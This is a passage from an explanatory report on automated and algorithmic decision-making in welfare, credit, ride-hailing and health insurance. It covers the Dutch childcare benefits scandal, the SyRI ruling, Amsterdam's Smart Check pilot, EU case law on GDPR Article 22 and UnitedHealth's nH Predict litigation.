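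So a lawful and transparent model would not have prevented the scandal. The same biased scores would have caused far less harm if the law had required families to repay only what they had wrongly received. But the model mattered because it influenced whose small mistakes came to light. Of two parents with the same missing signature, the one without Dutch citizenship was more likely to face a manual check, and could then have to repay money they had been entitled to.

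### The inquiries, the fines and the compensation

Parliament investigated the scandal twice. The first inquiry, which established what had happened, reported in December 2020 that the state had done parents an unprecedented injustice and, as the Dutch government later summarised it, had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second examined the causes and looked at fraud policy more widely. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, February 2024), found that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. Parliament passed harsh rules, the administration enforced them harshly and the courts accepted this for years.

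Amnesty International described the model's use of citizenship as racial profiling. The government replied that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor, because it checked only whether someone was Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. This is a poor defence, because even if a Ghanaian and a German received the same extra points, both received them for not being Dutch.

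In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) divides the sum among separate violations:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file without need | €750,000 |
| Using nationality in the risk model | €1,000,000 |
| Using nationality to search for organised fraud | €1,000,000 |

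In fining the tax authority for the model and the fraud searches, the regulator exceeded its usual maximum of €750,000 because both were discriminatory. It estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. The tax authority's false statements also counted against it. In July 2017 its head had told the regulator that the office held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Another official corrected this only in April 2019, so for almost two years even a regulator with legal powers to demand answers was misinformed about the system. In April 2022 the regulator added a fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

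By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation of at least €30,000, according to Amnesty International. Those payments alone total at least €570 million, about 200 times the November fine. The government also promised money to around 70,000 children, and the total cost has since reached billions of euros. The flat €30,000 payment was meant to be quick, but delays followed as political demands changed and the procedure grew more complex. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for the discrimination.

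### The SyRI judgment

While the public still didn't know about the childcare model, a court was considering a lawsuit by civil rights groups against another Dutch profiling system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined records from many government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains that people with the highest scores were labelled worth investigating. Their data then went to the responsible agency, which might examine their records, visit their homes to check their claims, or call them to a hearing in preparation for a penalty.

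On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A state may interfere with this right if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and if the interference is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on people's privacy.

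A court has to know what an intrusion consists of to judge whether it is proportionate. The government would not disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the government's description of how SyRI worked, which the claimants disputed, or rule out that the system picked people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. Its use in particular neighbourhoods made that risk more serious.

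Secrecy also weakened the individual's position. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. People who did not know this could not correct the data or object to its use. Leiden University reports that the court criticised a "serious lack of transparency" and found too few safeguards against intrusion. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* also stresses that the system could not be checked, and points to the risk of stigmatising whole neighbourhoods.

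This approach to secrecy is useful because the court did not need proof that SyRI had discriminated, which the claimants could never have obtained without the model. The state had to show that the intrusion was justified, so its refusal to explain the system counted against the state. The government did not appeal. But the court struck down only one piece of legislation, for its lack of safeguards, and did not forbid risk profiling in general, so a more open system could still be lawful. The judgment also did not affect the childcare model, which had different rules and which the claimants knew nothing about.

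### What an algorithm register can reveal

After the scandal, Amnesty International called for a public algorithm register, and the national one opened in December 2022. A register is the obvious remedy for the problem parents faced in 2015, when they could not look up whether a risk model existed. An accurate entry for that model would have listed Dutch citizenship among the inputs, and a lawyer or journalist would have quickly seen the problem.

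When the register began, government organisations had no legal duty to publish their systems in it, and many systems did not appear. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found 5 percent, or roughly 22, in the register. The number of entries has grown since, but the register does not record what is missing, so checking its completeness requires an independent count like the Court of Audit's.

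An algorithm register would not have covered some of what went wrong. The searches for Ghanaian applicants were ordinary database queries, which nobody would have thought to enter as an algorithm. The all-or-nothing repayment rule came from legislation and case law. Even from a perfect entry, a parent could not have learned that the model had selected her application.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) takes up an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation publishes information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. The paper calls transparency meaningful only when it also connects to people's lives and gives them a way to act. A register entry with technical detail but no route to an appeal is mostly nominal transparency for a parent, though it may be quite effective for a researcher,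 who can test its claims and tell the parent the results.

Amsterdam's entry for its Smart Check fraud model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register shows a more mundane limit. The city described the model, named its 15 data points and reported that it had analysed the model for bias. It said it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The entry gives a fair idea of what the city hoped for, but it was written too early to include the pilot's results.

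### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that avoided all of these mistakes. Smart Check would screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund explains that the city also hoped to spare applicants debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

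Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documents for its welfare fraud model as soon as they asked for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of their eight-month analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

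The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning model designed to show how each input affects the score. None of its 15 inputs was gender, nationality or ethnicity. The city trained it on past investigations, but the investigators' judgements of which cases were worth investigating were partly subjective. Cases labelled worth investigating were also overrepresented, making up more than half of the training data, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants in practice.

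A score above 0.56 triggered an investigation, in which officials could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
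| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

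No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the groups. If the model flags 40 percent of each group and a third of the flags are wrong in each, it wrongly flags 13.3 percent of each group. In these data, about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the others had nothing worth investigating, so the model would wrongly flag 25 percent of the blameless Dutch applicants (13.3/53) and 33 percent of the blameless non-Dutch applicants (13.3/40). Unless the groups have the same true rate of problems or the model wrongly flags no one, someone has to make a political choice about which inequality to accept, which Amsterdam at least did publicly.

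To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training cases, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse for files that had not deserved investigation. Before the change, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared in testing. But the gap between full-time parents and others grew, and the city tried to correct only biases linked to nationality.

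Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city still used the adjusted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The errors now fell on different people, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it was ending the project.

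The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will tend to flag too many people, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Smart Check differed from the childcare model in that the city had stated in advance what would count as success, measured it and stopped within months. The tax authority ran its model for years, and no one outside could measure anything.

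### Whether to predict at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. It argues that these systems share flaws that better engineering will not remove, so anyone who wants to deploy one should have to show that it is legitimate. On this view, the city could not have fixed Smart Check with better data and a higher threshold alone.

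Several of the flaws are easy to recognise in Amsterdam. A model rarely predicts what its deployer cares about. Smart Check learned to predict investigators' past judgements, which are only a rough guide to whether someone has claimed too much. The training data rarely match the people on whom the model is used, and technical corrections do not remove differences between groups. Wang and her co-authors add that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that a proper right to challenge decisions uses up the savings that justified automation. They also point out that an accurate prediction does not determine what should be done. A city that knows who is likely to make a mistake on a form could investigate those people or help them fill it in.

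The argument does not fit fraud screening perfectly. It concerns predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, while a fraud model estimates whether something is wrong with an application now. An investigator can check that within weeks, but nobody can check whether a person refused bail would have committed a crime. This makes fraud models easier to test and correct, provided that a wrong flag does no lasting harm in the meantime.

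The usual reply is that people are biased too, and Amsterdam had evidence of this from comparing the model with its existing process. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. They appeared to be slightly easier on non-Dutch applicants than on Dutch ones, so the first version of the model was worse in this respect. The adjusted version looked better than the caseworkers until the pilot.

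But the reply shows only that selection without a model needs testing as well. It gives no reason to expect that a model will do better. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. An agency can also choose some files at random, which gives every applicant the same chance of a check and requires no theory about who is likely to cheat. Random selection will find fewer errors per investigation than a good model would, but the loss may be small compared with a model that finds them at about the same rate as caseworkers did.

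The dispute is still open in the Netherlands. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

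## What European courts count as an automated decision

The Hague court struck down SyRI under a general right to privacy. The European Union also has a rule specifically for automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers companies as well as governments, and it gives people stronger rights when software alone decides about them than when a person does. This gives companies a reason to argue that a human or another company made the decision. A German credit agency and the ride-hailing company Uber made arguments of this kind and lost.

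### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict characteristics such as someone's reliability, health or finances.

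The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads the text's "right" not to face such decisions as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains.

The ban does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

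A separate transparency provision, Article 15(1)(h), allows someone who faces an automated decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Other articles require the deployer to provide the same information without being asked.

Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would let a deployer escape the article by having an employee click a button. European data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2017. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber rulings, the guidelines require a human contribution that is more than symbolic, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The caseworker who is legally required to refuse every rent claim above 50 points would not meet that standard, even though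 she signs the letter.

### SCHUFA and the lender who relied on its score

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with credit scores. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. The score expresses the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its business customers made the decisions.

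The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that it is one, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court considered the three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, or that software produced the score. On the last condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused loans to consumers with inadequate scores in almost all cases. It concluded that such a score significantly affects the consumer, even if the bank issues the refusal.

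A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom score below its cut-off. It refuses 196 of those 200. Its staff read the other 800 files carefully and refuse 240 of them because of low income or existing debts. The bank can truthfully say that most of its refusals, 240 out of 436, have nothing to do with the score. But an applicant below the cut-off has a 98 percent chance of refusal, and for that person the score decides the outcome. The Court's reasoning concerns what happens to people with poor scores, so the careful work on the other files would not help the bank.

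The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Each company could send her to the other, as the vendor, the manager and the caseworker could in the rent example. Treating the score as a decision makes SCHUFA, which knows how the score is calculated, responsible for explaining it.

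### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but a bank that refuses 70 percent of people with poor scores might or might not be drawing strongly on the scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, points out that the classification rests on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how lenders behave. In a later case the agency could dispute that finding, and the evidence would be in the lenders' files, which the applicant, and perhaps even the agency, cannot see.

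Oddly, the same score for the same person could be an automated decision when it goes to a bank that follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that gives it little weight. An agency therefore can't tell which rules apply to it without knowing how much its customers rely on its scores. But a test based on the agency's own description of its role would be worse for applicants, because it would have let SCHUFA exempt itself from the law.

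The Court was dealing with three parties and a specific gap between two companies, so the judgment may not extend to every official who routinely follows a score, although its reasoning fits them too. Where one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision, it already has the information, and the dispute is more likely to be about whether its employees did any real reviewing.

Under the judgment, SCHUFA's scores are lawful only if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German data protection law could authorise them, and doubted that it did, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German judges. It warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the ban without a valid legal basis, and that a national law authorising scores must still respect the GDPR's general principles,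 such as fairness and accuracy.

### What an explanation must contain

If a score is a decision, the person is entitled to an explanation, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the CJEU had to say what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay.

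The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK the logic behind her score, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that the company had broken the law. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough.

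CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had evidently come out differently. The explanation she had received therefore seemed to describe some other result. The judges appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check that the company had used the same rule.

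The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and her own result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. A company can't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated.

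A made-up formula shows why disclosure of the mathematics can leave a customer no wiser. Suppose an agency estimates the probability *p* that a customer will fail to pay as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −2 + 0.9*m* + 0.6*y*.

Here *m* is the number of times the customer has moved in three years, and *y* is 1 for anyone under 25 and 0 for everyone else. The phone company refuses anyone whose probability exceeds 50 percent. A 23-year-old who has moved twice gets *z* = 0.4 and a probability of 60 percent.

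Most customers could not use that formula. "We gave your data equal weighting" would be easier to read, but false. The company could instead tell the customer that with one fewer move, the estimate would have been 38 percent and she would have got the contract. The CJEU suggested this kind of answer when it said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

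The Court offered this method only as one possibility. It would not work well for a model like the Dutch childcare one, where changing a single entry usually made no difference to the highest-scoring parents.

The Court tied the explanation to its purpose of letting people use their right to give their side and contest the decision. This is a good test because it depends on what the recipient can do with the information, but it helps less when a company gives a false explanation. CK had grounds for suspicion because a good rating did not fit with a refusal. If the company had sent a plausible but wrong explanation, she would probably have had no reason to pursue the case.

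### How courts weigh trade secrets

Companies cite the risk that competitors will copy a system, as well as the risk that people will game it. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's weights may well qualify.

Under Austrian law, a person normally had no right of access if an answer would reveal a business secret, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on such a secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It can limit disclosure, but it can't let the company withhold all information.

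The important change is that an authority now judges a company's claim to secrecy, which the company itself has a strong incentive to accept. The authority can also compare the company's explanation with the model, which offers some protection against false explanations, but only for people whose cases reach the authority. In the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, by contrast, the company kept its weights secret even from the court that upheld the sentence.

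Explaining a decision also conflicts less with keeping the formula secret than companies tend to suggest. A customer doesn't need the full formula, so a company can often give her a good answer without exposing it. If she learns that one fewer move would have been enough, she still knows little about how the agency scores everybody else. Pooling thousands of such answers might reveal a good deal, but that is an argument for a judge to consider in a particular case.

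The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, yet more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a refusal for that long, so the ruling will help ordinary customers mainly if companies change their standard letters.

### Why Uber's human reviewers did not count

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and a rival, Ola. The Dutch courts heard them because both companies ran their European business through the Netherlands. Uber argued that its own staff had made the decisions at issue, whereas SCHUFA had argued that another company made the decision in its case.

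One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told the drivers the decision was final, and that only one of the four messages described what the driver had allegedly done.

Uber argued that software only started the process. A program with dozens of rules flagged possible fraud, and specialists then investigated under internal protocols. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

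Uber's procedure provides for trained staff, a second opinion and a duty to look beyond the software's output, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that it had worked that way for these drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the company did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the three drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and whose outcome had depended on that conversation.

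The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove that its Kraków team did more than rubber-stamp the software's flags. It did not establish that the team had rubber-stamped every one. Placing the burden of proof on Uber was sensible, since only Uber could know what its employees did. To defend itself, Uber could have produced records of how long reviews took and how often the reviewers overruled the software.

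An interview is an imperfect sign of real review, because a manager can hold one after making up their mind. But it does add information that the software is likely to lack, such as a driver's explanation that a long detour in the records was due to a closed road.

### Fares, trips and the drivers left without an explanation

The other two cases were about daily work. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated their "earnings profiles" and "fraud probability scores". A single fare may be too small to affect anyone significantly, but Uber's dynamic pricing applied to every passenger. The court therefore considered the pricing "taken as a whole", as a series of decisions that determined a driver's income, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

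The judges largely granted the requests for information in these cases. Metikoš writes that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. This comes close to what the CJEU required two years later, although a bare list of factors and weights might not be easy enough to understand to meet the CJEU's standard.

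Uber and Ola also cited trade secrets to justify withholding information, and Uber warned that fraudsters could use it to evade its checks. The court held that a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets. In its message to the fourth driver, Uber had already shown that it could describe the conduct it objected to.

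The rulings had a weak spot. The court held that the right to information about the logic exists only for decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš argues that the wording also allows a broader reading, because it promises the information "at least" in those cases, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request about a partly automated decision in 2020. On the Amsterdam reading, a driver whose case gets a genuine but mistaken human review has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the software influenced the reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this gap when the human nearly always follows a score. (The AI Act has since created a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.)

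According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union involved, the Amsterdam District Court found in October 2023 that Uber still had not properly explained the dismissals of two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, even though they had won their case. The €584,000 penalty was to rise by €4,000 for each further day Uber failed to comply.

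### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, after a complaint from more than 170 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

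The Dutch regulator's finding went further than the Amsterdam court's. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that the case covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator considered that no human was involved in any of these, whereas the drivers in the 2023 case had at least a nominal review.

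Uber disputes this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It replied that suspensions for fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to object. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people the practice affected.

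Whether permanent deactivation counts as an automated decision will depend on evidence about what Uber's staff did. The temporary suspensions differ because a review that starts after the software has blocked an account comes too late to prevent the loss of income. A two-day block may only slightly inconvenience someone who drives on weekends, but it could cost a full-time driver the week's rent.

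Another lawsuit would extend Article 22 well beyond dismissals. WIE International, a non-profit foundation, represents Uber drivers from seven countries in a Dutch class action. In a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it argues that Uber breaks the ban every time its software sets a driver's pay or assigns a trip. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that the system lowered hourly earnings for 48 percent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, who lost an average of €7,508 a year. The claimant's figures are preliminary. They are based on data that drivers requested about themselves and may not be typical of all drivers.

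If the foundation wins, Uber could hardly have an employee approve every fare. It would have to change how it sets pay or show that an exception applies, most obviously that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

### SCHUFA's new score and the proposal to amend Article 22

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in 2026. It adds up points for 12 published criteria, such as how long someone has lived at their current address and the age of their oldest credit card, so people can follow the calculation themselves. This provides much of the explanation OQ wanted and weakens the claim that a credit agency cannot operate without hiding its factors. But a bank that refuses everyone below a fixed number of points still draws strongly on the score, even if the points are easy to understand.

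In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new wording would list the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. This would change less than it seems to, since the CJEU already treats the article as a ban with exceptions. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

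This second change matters more. A bank with loan officers can currently expect the objection that automation isn't necessary, because its staff could read the applications. Under the proposed wording, that objection would fail. Customers would keep the right to ask for a human and contest the result, but could use it only after a refusal, one person at a time. The amendment can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree to it.

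### The Platform Work Directive

EU law has moved in the opposite direction for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber that organise work through digital platforms. Its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees, so a platform can't avoid them by calling its workers independent contractors.

The Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. A platform would breach this rule if it let its software block drivers suspected of fraud and reviewed the blocks only afterwards, even if a block lasted only a day. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

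Workers can also demand an explanation of decisions that an automated system only supported. This removes the problem Metikoš identified, because a driver no longer has to prove that the human review was a formality before learning what the software contributed.

The Directive's rules on reviewers are more specific than Article 22. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision. The Directive also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so.

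Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Drivers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, they have to rely on Article 22 and existing national law until its parliament acts. The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where many of the drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases worked.

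## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and who decides when care ends

American courts are now considering whether the humans who sign a decision really make it, a question similar to the one in the Uber cases. The case concerns nursing care for old people. Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, lets its members choose a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount per member, so the insurer saves money when a patient leaves a nursing facility sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a program called nH Predict to forecast how long patients will stay. In November 2023, patients and their families sued, alleging that the program had taken over a decision that belongs to doctors. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

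### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth acquired the program in 2020 when it bought naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group gave its fullest public account of the program in a February court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The filing adds that the program estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will get, what help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital.

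If a forecast like this indicates that a patient will probably go home in two weeks, someone can order safety equipment and arrange home care before then.

A forecast can be right on average and wrong for most individuals. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 25 and 31 days in a facility. The average is 17 days. If the insurer stopped paying for everyone after day 17, four of the ten would lose coverage for a combined 26 days of care they still needed.

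A database of past stays records how long people stayed, which may not be how long they needed to. If insurers cut some of those stays short, a program trained on them will predict shorter stays.

### How the forecast reaches a decision

About 2,000 care coordinators work for naviHealth. They are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, and most handle patients who are already in a facility. UnitedHealth Group says that a coordinator may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that the care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The physician reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. Among other things, the patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide.

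According to the company, coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though they have the final say on the schedule. The company says the physicians do not rely on the program. It also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using it to review requests for admission, and that it is not used at all for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

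If this is accurate, nH Predict is decision support, and the person who can refuse care has the authority and medical training to decide differently.

The plaintiffs, by contrast, allege that naviHealth set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the program projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. The complaint cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT for this target. In the status report *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the insurance industry critic Potter (2026) attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

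The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. He could not exercise for a month while the fractures healed, and then began physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July 2022 and then stopped, writing that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His family says his therapist's notes recorded paralysis and weakness, and the company did not read them. UnitedHealth denies ignoring his records. The family appealed and lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

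### How a forecast can steer a decision that a doctor signs

Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may read the file and sign every denial, while the forecast still influences which patients face a denial and when.

The forecast could affect when coverage ends by influencing when reviews take place. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care, and each review carries a 10 percent chance that a physician wrongly ends coverage. If the program forecasts 14 days, the coordinator might schedule reviews for days 14 and 21. If it forecasts 24 days, there might be a single review on day 24. The patient's chance of losing coverage too early is 19 percent with the shorter forecast and 10 percent with the longer one, even if the physicians are equally careful in both cases and never see the forecast.

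A target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast would add pressure on the coordinators. For a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours. The target may have applied to a coordinator's whole caseload rather than to each patient, which would be more reasonable. But a hundred patients with that forecast would then have 17 spare days between them, and one slow recovery could use them all. A coordinator can't deny care, but one who is about to miss the target has a reason to refer the next doubtful case to a physician instead of approving another week.

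Physicians may also have little time to review each case. There are about 16 coordinators for each physician. If each coordinator referred one case per working day, a physician working eight hours would have about half an hour per case. With three referrals per coordinator, that would fall to about ten minutes. A physician who is short of time may rely on the coordinator's summary. If the summary includes the program's estimate, experiments on automation bias give reason to worry that the physician will defer to it too readily.

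The company's records could help settle this. Recovery times vary widely, as they do among the ten patients above, so coverage should end at widely varying times if physicians respond only to the patient's condition. If the end dates cluster tightly around the forecast, the forecast is probably influencing the decisions, whoever signs them. Some clustering would happen anyway, since a good forecast is often close to the truth and reviews tend to fall near the expected discharge. A fair test would therefore compare these patients with similar patients whose coordinators never saw a forecast.

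The best public figure is much cruder and comes from an October 2024 report by a US Senate investigations subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). This is decent evidence that the new arrangement as a whole led to more denials. It is weaker evidence that nH Predict itself was responsible, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time. The figure also covers types of hospital where the company says it does not use nH Predict. An insurer whose denial rate doubles ought to be able to explain why, but the increase does not prove that the additional denials were wrong.

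### What patients learn and how they appeal

A patient whose coverage is ending gets a short standard notice. UnitedHealth Group explains that Medicare also has a form for a detailed explanation, but that patients receive it only if they appeal. They must therefore decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons.

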